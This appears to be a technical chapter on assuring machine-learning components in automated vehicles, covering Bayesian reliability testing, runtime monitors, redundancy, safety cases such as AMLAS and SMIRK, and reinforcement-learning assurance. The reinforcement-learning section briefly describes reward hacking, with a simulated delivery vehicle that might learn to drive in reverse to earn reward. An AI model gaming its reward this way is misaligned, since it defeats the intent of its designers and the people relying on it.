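Engineers usually have some evidence about a system's failure rate before they test it, such as simulation results or the knowledge that a simple emergency brake backs up the detector. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a prior probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Nobody has enough evidence to specify the whole distribution, and when failures are rare, its shape can determine the result.

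Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for automated vehicles, engineers state an engineering goal ε and their confidence θ that the system already meets it. The mathematics then searches every distribution consistent with that statement for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, a limit less strict than ε, is at least

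θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, so they are as hard as possible to tell apart.

Suppose the team aimed for at most one missed sign in 50,000 and wants 95 per cent confidence that the system misses no more than one in 5,000. If the team was 90 per cent confident before testing that it had met its goal, it needs about 4,150 signs without a miss. At 50 per cent prior confidence it needs 16,400, and at 10 per cent 28,600. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to fatal crashes. Their example is a vehicle designed to be 100 times safer than a human driver. Showing that it is at least as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles without a death at 90 per cent prior confidence and 476 million at 10 per cent. The ordinary zero-failure calculation gives 275 million.

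The reduction in testing comes from the prior. The team was already 90 per cent confident before the 4,150-sign test, which raised its confidence only to 95 per cent. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the engineers did not specify, but it takes the 90 per cent as given. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, but concede that nobody knows how to justify a prior strong enough for the safety levels now wanted.

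A single miss can make this formula require more signs than the ordinary calculation. The formula then also needs a floor, the lowest miss rate that the engineers think possible, which no team can measure. If the floor is one in a million, one miss raises the requirement from 4,150 signs to about 30,000, against 24,000 in the ordinary calculation. If the floor is one in a billion, the requirement is about 65,000. A lower floor increases the requirement because, in the worst case, any good detector is then nearly perfect, so even one miss strongly suggests a bad one.

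Poor records are another problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log records only that four decisions were wrong, engineers have to guess how many were dangerous, and the paper shows that even guesses that seem cautious can lead to overconfident claims. Labelling the errors is also difficult, because when a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, someone has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

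### Adding up the operating profile

A different reply tackles representativeness. The operating profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and add the results, weighted by how often each cell occurs:

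λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the overall probability of an error, Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate in that cell. Three broad conditions can stand in for the cells:

| Condition | Share of signs | Miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.000090 |
| Clear night | 9% | 0.0005 | 0.000045 |
| Snow on the sign | 1% | 0.02 | 0.000200 |

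The total is 0.000335, or about one miss in 3,000, so the detector fails its requirement. Snow-covered signs are 1 per cent of all signs but account for 60 per cent of the misses. If snow becomes ten times as common, mostly replacing clear days, the rate rises to about one in 470, which the team can calculate without running another test. If the team removes snow from the operational design domain, the rate falls to about one in 7,300 and the detector passes.

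The calculation depends on knowing the error rate everywhere. If 0.1 per cent of signs appear in conditions the team has never tested, and the team cautiously counts them all as missed, those signs alone add 0.001 to the total, five times the limit. Zhao and colleagues need a correct label for every cell, and where they have no data, they use the model's most frequent answer. A model that consistently misreads signs in some untested condition would then count as correct there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label such regions.

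In their simplest experiment, a network classified points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent, while their method estimated 0.489 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.490 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. That limit follows from their formula only if the figure they print as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the upper limit is about 0.9 per cent.

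Photographs have too many dimensions to divide into cells this way, so Zhao and colleagues compressed them first and examined only the most common cells. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the estimated error was 23 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent on the ordinary test. The method counts errors on slightly altered versions of each picture, so the estimate depends on how often such alterations occur in real use. Zhao and colleagues list this as a problem they have not solved.

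### What driverless fleets have shown

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They started from the US rate of about one death per 92 million miles and calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, if some deaths occurred during testing, would take about 5 billion miles.

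Fleets have since driven distances on the scale of the first figure. Waymo, the largest US operator, reported 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million miles with human driving. Reported injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

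The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, published its own comparison in July 2026. It found that driverless Waymo vehicles were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable (Streetsblog, 2026).

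RAND's arithmetic still holds, but it was about deaths, which are rare. Waymo puts the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse at 0.21 per million miles and its own rate at 0.01. By the rule of three (three divided by the rate), 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show an improvement on that benchmark. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about two deaths in 200 million miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance could easily be luck.

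Comparisons of injuries also have to account for empty vehicles. About half of the driverless crashes that Jang examined involved a vehicle with no passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared and in 66 per cent of the human ones. When he counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty vehicles explain about two-fifths of the gap. His paper is a preprint and compares the severity and types of crashes, so it does not refute the finding that driverless cars crash less often.

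The fleet data are good evidence that these vehicles crash less often than human drivers where they operate, mostly in warm cities, but they provide little evidence about driving in snow. They also describe whole vehicles with several kinds of sensor, so nobody can work out the miss rate of a single detector from them. Most of the evidence was collected after the vehicles were already carrying passengers, too late to support the original decision to release them.

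### One failure per 10,000 hours

In September 2026, China's standardisation administration approved a project to draft an international standard for AI safety in cars, according to the state broadcaster CRI in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Experts from China and the United States will lead the work, with others from Germany, France and Japan taking part. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told CRI that automated driving must fail no more than once per 10,000 hours of operation, and that the standard must divide this failure rate among AI subsystems in different scenarios. CRI gives no ISO number for the project, so its relation to the new parts of ISO 8800 is unclear.

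Showing that a system meets a target of this size takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible, but the target is ten times looser than the limit for SIL 1. If the target is divided equally among ten subsystems, each may fail once per 100,000 hours, and showing that takes 300,000 failure-free hours. If a subsystem had to meet the same limit in snow, and snow made up 1 per cent of driving, the fleet would need to drive 30 million hours to collect 300,000 hours in snow.

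The shares add up to the total only if every subsystem's failure counts as a failure of the vehicle. When one subsystem can cover for another, adding their failure rates is too strict, but multiplying them is too lenient if the same conditions, such as snow, can make both fail.

CRI also does not explain what counts as a failure. The term can hardly mean a fatal crash. At 30 mph, the fatality rate RAND used for human drivers comes to about one death per 3 million hours. If a vehicle failed once per 10,000 hours, its other safeguards and the people around it would have to prevent a death in all but one of every 300 failures to match human drivers.

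## Safeguards around the model and what they cost

Engineers can accept some errors from the stop-sign detector and reduce the resulting risk with safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle. However, some of these safeguards activate when nothing is wrong.

### Where the AI sits

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes three ways to combine AI with functional safety. AI can work inside a safety function, as when the detector's output makes the vehicle brake. A conventional safety function can also guard equipment that AI controls. For example, a radar system with fixed rules can brake for crossing cars whatever the learned software does. Finally, engineers can use AI to design a safety function, for example by searching for good braking settings in simulation. When the report came out, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade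 it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the report, sets out a scheme for grading AI by its role and how well engineers can check it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automated decisions | The detector's report triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses brake wear |
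| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A model proposes braking settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A separate emergency brake backs up the detector |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A voice assistant runs on an isolated computer |

Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III.

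If the radar brake provides the required protection, the detector moves from level A1 to level C. It does not reach level D, because a worse detector makes the vehicle rely on the brake more often. If the detector belongs to Class III, the brake alone does not make it acceptable, because the scheme has no adequate requirements for that class at any level from A1 to C.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024 and listed it as a committee draft by June 2026. The second part gives guidance. The third gives examples, and its voting and comment period closed in April 2026. According to BSI, specialists in AI and functional safety are writing the series together. DIN, the German standards body, says in its notice *Artificial intelligence* that engineers should use the requirements alongside the applicable functional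 safety standards, so TS 22440 will not replace ISO 26262.

### A limiter that can overrule the model

A limiter, or safety cage, is a conventional program that keeps a model's output within safe bounds. Suppose a learned planner chooses the vehicle's speed. The limiter takes the distance d to the nearest object ahead from a radar and calculates the highest speed v from which the vehicle can still stop:

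v·t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. If the planner's speed is above the limit, the limiter reduces it to the limit. With an object 40 metres ahead, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 20 metres per second. If engineers allow for a wet road on which the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to just under 15. The vehicle then has to keep to the lower limit on dry days too, unless it can measure the grip of the road.

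TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to have the model. A limit on the output may also come too late. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second is already unable to stop in time when it is 30 metres from an obstacle. Engineers can use barrier functions to define a set of states that the vehicle can stay in even under the worst control inputs they allow for. A conventional controller takes over before the vehicle leaves that set. These sets tend to be conservative, which reduces performance further.

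Engineers can review and test a limiter or an emergency brake with ordinary methods, and it also reduces what they have to show about the network. Suppose the vehicle may drive past no more than one stop sign in 500,000 without either the detector or the emergency brake responding as needed. By the rule of three, showing this for the detector alone takes 1.5 million signs without a miss. If the brake fails no more than once in 100 times when needed, the detector may miss one sign in 5,000. The engineers then need 15,000 signs for the detector and 300 trials for the brake. (Two claims at 95 per cent confidence guarantee only 90 per cent for the pair.)

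The saving depends on the brake working as well after a missed sign as it does in general. Suppose snow causes 60 per cent of the misses, and the brake fails one time in five in snow because ice covers the radar. Across all missed signs, the brake then fails about one time in eight, and the combined failure rate is one in 40,000 instead of one in 500,000. The engineers therefore have to test the brake in the conditions where the detector tends to miss signs.

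A limiter works best when a simple measurement reveals the danger. For example, an infusion pump can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever a model recommends, although a wrong dose below the maximum would still pass. A stop sign is harder to enforce, because the distance limiter permits 20 metres per second straight through the junction if the road ahead is empty. Engineers could use a second learned detector to give the limiter the positions of stop signs, but the limiter would then depend on the kind of component it was meant to guard against.

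### Why a second model helps less than expected

A redundant design runs two or more channels side by side. With two detectors, the vehicle could brake if either one reports a sign. This reduces misses but adds false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames without a sign, and they rarely do so in the same frame, the pair raises false alarms in nearly 2 per cent of those frames. Requiring both detectors to report a sign has the opposite effect. With three detectors, the vehicle can follow the majority. The team can also make the vehicle slow down when the detectors' outputs differ, but this does not catch mistakes that all the detectors make together.

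The probability that detectors A and B both miss a sign is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If the detectors fail independently, the last factor is B's ordinary miss rate. Suppose snow covers 1 per cent of signs, and each detector misses half of the snow-covered signs and one in 1,000 of the others. Each detector then misses about 0.6 per cent of all signs. If they failed independently, both would miss about one sign in 28,000.

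But a sign that A has missed is probably covered in snow, so the chance that B misses it too is about 42 per cent. Together they miss one sign in 400, which is 70 times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent across all signs. This is true even if their errors are independent among the snow-covered signs.

Shared training data can make the result worse. If annotators failed to label some kinds of sign in the images used to train both models, both may miss those kinds of sign on the road. Suppose B misses every snow-covered sign that A misses. The probability that B misses a sign, given that A has missed it, rises to about 83 per cent, and the pair misses one sign in 200. One detector alone would miss one in 167, so the second adds very little.

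The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests several ways to make redundant channels differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases, but the example shows that this is not enough when the same cases are hard for every model. A different source of information offers more protection. For example, a map of stop signs still includes a sign covered in snow, and a camera can detect a new sign that is missing from the map.

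Under TR 5469, a team that relies on redundancy should also demonstrate through simulation that the networks have no common-cause failures, meaning failures with a shared source. Testing cannot rule out such failures, but it can put an upper limit on the probability that B misses a sign that A has missed. Only the signs that A misses count as trials. If B finds all of 30 such signs, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that B misses no more than 10 per cent of them. At A's miss rate of 0.6 per cent, collecting those 30 takes about 5,000 signs. If A misses only one sign in 5,000, it takes about 150,000.

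### Unfamiliar inputs and departures from the domain

A runtime monitor watches a component in use and triggers a fallback when its output should not be relied on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to illustrate three situations that a monitor might have to detect. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a vehicle built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from so few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because the team chose the training settings with the best overall score.

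A monitor detects a departure from the domain by comparing measured conditions with written limits. For example, it could estimate visibility and slow the vehicle to 10 metres per second when visibility falls to 100 metres. The monitor can check only conditions that the vehicle measures, and wrong measurements make its checks unreliable. Hodge and colleagues mention software that calculates a temperature in Celsius for a system that uses another scale. Even with perfect measurements, the monitor can miss a problem such as snow covering a sign on a clear morning after a snowfall, when visibility and rainfall may be well within their limits.

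To detect unfamiliar inputs, a monitor compares each image, or the network's internal response to it, with records from training. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system built for research, includes such a check. Checking each input value against a permitted range rarely finds gaps in the training data, because an unfamiliar image can be made up of pixels that are each ordinary. The monitor therefore has to assess combinations of values and how they change over time. Some monitors use the network's confidence instead, but TR 5469 cautions that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

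Either approach is likely to miss a gap caused by poor training settings, because the affected images may look much like the training data. A monitor on the output can catch some of these errors, for example by rejecting a sign that jumps ten metres between successive images. It works poorly for a missed stop sign, since "no sign" is a plausible answer for most stretches of road.

A monitor can itself be a learned model. Under TR 5469, engineers should then justify how independent it is of the model it watches, for the same reason as with two detectors. Hodge and colleagues also want the team to plan how to respond to an alert, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the underlying problem. The alerts can later help the team choose images for retraining.

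### SafeML in a simulated platoon

Arshadizadeh and colleagues tested a monitor called SafeML in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at short distances. A network trained on German traffic signs read the speed limit. SafeML compared the image with training images of the class the network reported, because the true class is unknown on the road.

For each of the red, green and blue channels, the program calculated the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another. It then used resampling to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large. Under the paper's formula, SafeML flags an image if this probability is 0.01 or less in any channel, although one sentence in the paper says all three must deviate.

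A Bayesian network combined the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It gave probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", each with a recommended action. In a critical ML failure, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

Without SafeML, a misread sign could go unnoticed. If the vehicle was driving below the limit the model reported, the Bayesian network assigned a probability of 42 per cent to "fully safe" and 4 per cent to the fallback state, whether or not the model had read the sign correctly. In one case with SafeML, the model read a 30 km/h sign as 60 while the vehicle was driving at 40. SafeML flagged the image, the probability of the fallback state rose to 54 per cent, and that of "fully safe" fell to 2 per cent. The other readings, such as the distance between vehicles,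 indicated no danger.

The flag clearly changes the vehicle's response, but the 54 per cent figure comes from the conditional probabilities in the Bayesian network and does not show that the platoon would crash less often. In the paper's ten cases with SafeML in use, SafeML flagged eight images, of which the model had misread six and read two correctly. The table lists the two unflagged images as correct readings, though the text calls one a misreading. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors. They concentrated on misread images, so these cases cannot give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving.

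Speed-limit signs for 60 and 80 have nearly the same colours, so comparing colour values should reveal a dark or partly hidden sign more readily than a misread digit. The misread image in the paper is indeed dark and partly hidden. A single photograph also usually has a narrower range of colours than a class of training images, which might explain some false alarms. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider the false alarms non-disruptive, but they did not measure how much of its savings in fuel and road space a platoon loses each time the vehicles fall back.

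### Two hundred false alarms for each error caught

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it intervenes. Suppose one input in 10,000 would cause the model to make a hazardous error, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of these inputs but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and raise about 20,000 false alarms, or roughly 210 for each hazard caught.

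If the monitor checks one input a second, it will cause more than one needless intervention a minute. To reduce this to one needless intervention per hazard caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 50 to about one in 10,500. The vehicle could instead wait for three alarms in a row before intervening. If false alarms were independent, only eight in a million inputs would complete a run of three, but a low sun can cause false alarms for minutes at a time. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle would also travel another 40 metres during the two extra seconds of waiting.

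A detection rate does not measure this cost. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin et al., 2022) proposes three measures that separate a monitor's benefit from its cost. Safety gain is how much the monitor reduces hazard, residual hazard is how much hazard remains, and availability cost is how much the monitor reduces the system's performance on its task. To calculate them, engineers first have to state how the model's predictions affect both safety and the task.

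The table applies these measures to three settings of a hypothetical monitor. In this example, one in ten uncaught hazardous errors leads to a collision. One in 1,000 interventions also causes a collision, whether or not the intervention was needed, perhaps because another vehicle hits this one from behind. The number of needless interventions serves as a proxy for lost availability. All figures in the table are per million inputs.

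| Detection and false-alarm rates | Errors caught | Needless interventions | Residual hazard (collisions) | Safety gain (collisions avoided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | – |
| 95% and 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 20.6 | −10.6 |
| 80% and 0.2% | 80 | 2,000 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 50% and 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The most sensitive setting catches the most errors but doubles the number of collisions, because its interventions cause 20. It would reduce collisions only if fewer than about one in 2,100 interventions caused one. The middle setting avoids the most collisions, but a manufacturer might reasonably prefer the least sensitive one, which avoids one fewer collision and makes only a twentieth as many needless interventions.

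### Choosing what happens after an alarm

These results depend as much on the fallback as on the monitor. If a medical imaging model flags 2 per cent of 500 scans a day as unfamiliar, a doctor reads ten more scans a day. A train can usually stop on the track, though this causes a delay, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. On a motorway, slowing slightly and leaving a larger gap is far less risky than stopping in a traffic lane. Engineers can define several levels of risk with a response for each, as in the platooning study's Bayesian network, and reserve the most disruptive responses for the highest levels.

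Handing control to a person is not always safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated vehicle is going so slowly, and takes over.

Engineers have to analyse any fallback that takes over from the model for hazards of its own. For some products, a fallback makes it much easier to argue that the system is safe, because a conventional limiter or a doctor can take over without relying on the model. But a vehicle that has to leave the motorway after a camera alarm still has to find the hard shoulder. If it uses the same camera's images, the fallback can fail for the reason that triggered it. A separate sensor or a stopping place already marked on a map would avoid this, though engineers then have to show that it works in the snow or fog that might have caused the alarm.

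## Building the safety case for a learned component

Analysing the hazards, testing the detector and designing its safeguards produces many documents. The safety case shows whoever approves the release how these documents fit together and whether they are enough.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one stop sign in 5,000". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as the record of a test on 15,000 signs without a miss. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the team has to argue that the trials were independent, that the test signs resemble those the vehicle will meet, and that nobody has changed the network since the test. Each reason is also a claim that needs evidence, so the case branches into a tree, with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use at the top and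 test reports, logs and review records at the bottom.

Engineers often draw this tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, and the strategies used to divide claims into smaller ones. Other symbols mark the context in which a claim holds, such as the operational design domain, and the assumptions that the case leaves unproved.

### The six stages of AMLAS

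The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides argument patterns, which are tree-shaped templates with blanks, and describes the work needed to fill them in. The team builds the safety case while it develops the component, completing an argument at the end of each stage and returning to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

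| Stage | What the team claims | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model correctly express those on the component | ML safety requirements and the results of their review |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to build and check such a model | Data requirements, their justification, three datasets, a log of how the team produced them, and validation results |
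| 4. Learning | The team developed the model appropriately | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept out of development | A verification log and results |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model runs inside the system | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

The scoping requirements do not mention machine learning. For example, at 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. If a conventional component or a person provides backup, the engineers can set less demanding requirements for the model. In the second stage, they turn the requirement into something measurable on a model's output. "Correct position" might become a rule that no bounding box is more than 10 per cent larger than the smallest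 box that contains the whole pedestrian.

The safety case's claim about the data is limited, because no dataset can guarantee a safe model. The deployment stage covers how the rest of the system responds when the model is wrong, so the team has to predict and record the model's typical errors.

AMLAS covers only the ML component. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the vehicle's engineers have given the component the right safety requirements, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption. The method is mainly for models that learn once from labelled data, such as the stop-sign detector. Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, has written fragments of such an argument for that detector.

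### A complete case for an empty road

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people outside York. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians. It runs only in a simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real vehicle. They kept its operational design domain small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

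A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car is less than 4 seconds from hitting one, a neural network called YOLOv5s looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car then brakes as hard as it can. At 70 km/h it covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the performance requirements.

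The only system-level safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for anything else ("ghost braking"). Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, and can do almost nothing about ghost braking. From these two hazards they derived two ML safety requirements, six performance requirements, four robustness requirements and 20 data requirements.

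They generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each walk or run through 616 scenarios, and five simple shapes, such as a cone, each cross the road in 20. The team divided the data by figure, training the network on two men, one woman and a cylinder, and verifying it on a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Detecting a child is stronger evidence when the network has not trained on one. In the whole dataset, one human figure in eight is a child, close to the share of under-20s among pedestrians killed in Sweden, but this proportion can mislead because the training images contain no children.

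The check for unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs images like those in its training data well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. SMIRK rejects a detection when the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004. Comparing whole images did not work because the background outweighed the object, so the team compared only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. The check was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

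Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

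The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, by a factor of four on the developers' own test data. With the check, the component met that limit easily, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it satisfies every requirement. But one requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, while the test allowed 3 per cent to fail. The observed failure rate of 2.3 per cent is within the test's limit but above the 1 per cent that the requirement allows, so neither version meets all the requirements as written.

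Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false positives but also discarded 2,762 correct detections. This exchange is defensible in a system whose driver can still brake, but the averages hide how unevenly it affected pedestrians. By the published counts, 2,546 of the discarded detections show the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. With the check on, the component misses him in about 9 per cent of images within 50 metres, which would break the 7 per cent limit if that limit applied to each kind of pedestrian separately. Borg and colleagues report him under "males" and name children as the most troublesome group. They do not mention him in their log of erroneous behaviour, although they expect road workers in SMIRK's operating domain.

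The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of values from different conditions occurs in at least one scenario. In all 25, SMIRK braked as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, roughly the rate in the first collision, would have cut the impact speed to about 11. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the car barely slowed. They measured the braking delay from the moment of the radar's report, so their measurement would not reveal whether the report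 itself was late.

SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes in 13 further scenarios, and it also passed repeats of all 38 scenarios with slightly altered numbers. The construction worker appears in four of the scenarios and their four repeats. SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the check has rejected it, so if the check wrongly rejected him at the start of an encounter, SMIRK would not brake for him. If this happened in 9 per cent of encounters, there would still be a 47 per cent chance (0.91⁸) that all eight runs would succeed.

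### Three lessons from SMIRK

Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data are weakest in their negative examples, the things that are not pedestrians. Dogs, signposts and shadows, which a real camera records incidentally, appear in the simulator only if somebody adds them to a script. The only non-pedestrian object in the development data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23 per cent of the images. The team used those data to set the detector's confidence threshold to meet the limit on false positives, and the detector then mistook cones and spheres for people. The shapes also shared a single simplified radar signature, so the ghost-braking tests provide little evidence about real objects.

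The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what its test results meant. At an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5, a box around only part of a real pedestrian can count as a false positive, even though braking would be right. None of the 23 false positives that remained after the check was a shape. It is also impossible to calculate an ordinary false-positive rate, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent. The team therefore used "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car, and recommends internal training on the terms.

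The last lesson is about the fitness function, the score used to choose which candidate model to keep. YOLOv5's default score is 10 per cent average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and 90 per cent the mean over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose one candidate scores 0.95 and 0.60 on these measures and another scores 0.90 and 0.70. Their default totals are 0.635 and 0.72, which favours the second candidate because its boxes fit more tightly. The SMIRK team used only the first measure, partly because it is easier to explain, and would have kept the first candidate. Finding pedestrians may well matter more for a braking system than outlining them precisely, but this is a judgement about safety, and Borg and colleagues want the whole team to agree on it.

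### When there is no dataset

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to earn more. It generates its data as it acts, so the team cannot collect and check them beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case under the name AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the data stage, where a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers do not see replace the three datasets. The usual data requirements then apply to the simulator and the training plan. For example, the simulator must reproduce real dynamics accurately, and training must return to important situations often enough.

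Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. The vehicle earns reward by approaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A program can earn a high reward in ways nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. This vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its cargo. The verification team therefore measures the vehicle's behaviour rather than its reward.

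The vehicle passed the developers' test of 1,000 random trials, reaching the goal in 60.2 per cent of them, and the verification team's test of 500 random trials. When the verifiers ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23. Imrie and colleagues count both results as failures and recommend returning to the data stage.

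The evidence about unsafe zones is stronger than the evidence about reaching the goal. The vehicle reached the goal in 57.6 per cent of 250 trials, only six missions short of the target, which could be due to chance. The developers' test passed by only two missions in 1,000. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but all the tests report averages. The average could be 16 even if many missions took well over 20 steps, so even the random trials do not show that the vehicle met this requirement.

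### Writing down the doubts

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, keeps claims, arguments and evidence but restricts the kinds of steps an argument may take. In the stop-sign case, engineers could replace the vague claim "reliable enough" with "misses at most one sign in 5,000". They could replace a claim about all future signs with one about a random sample of journeys, divide that claim into clear days, nights and snow, and calculate the overall miss rate from the three parts. Another kind of step adds the test reports as evidence. Each step can carry a side claim that justifies it, for instance that the three conditions cover every sign the vehicle will meet.

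The framework also introduces defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim about snow might be that the annotators skipped some snow-covered signs. The team could refute this by having the winter images rechecked. If the doubt remains, the team must change the claim or explicitly accept the doubt as a residual risk. The aim is a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

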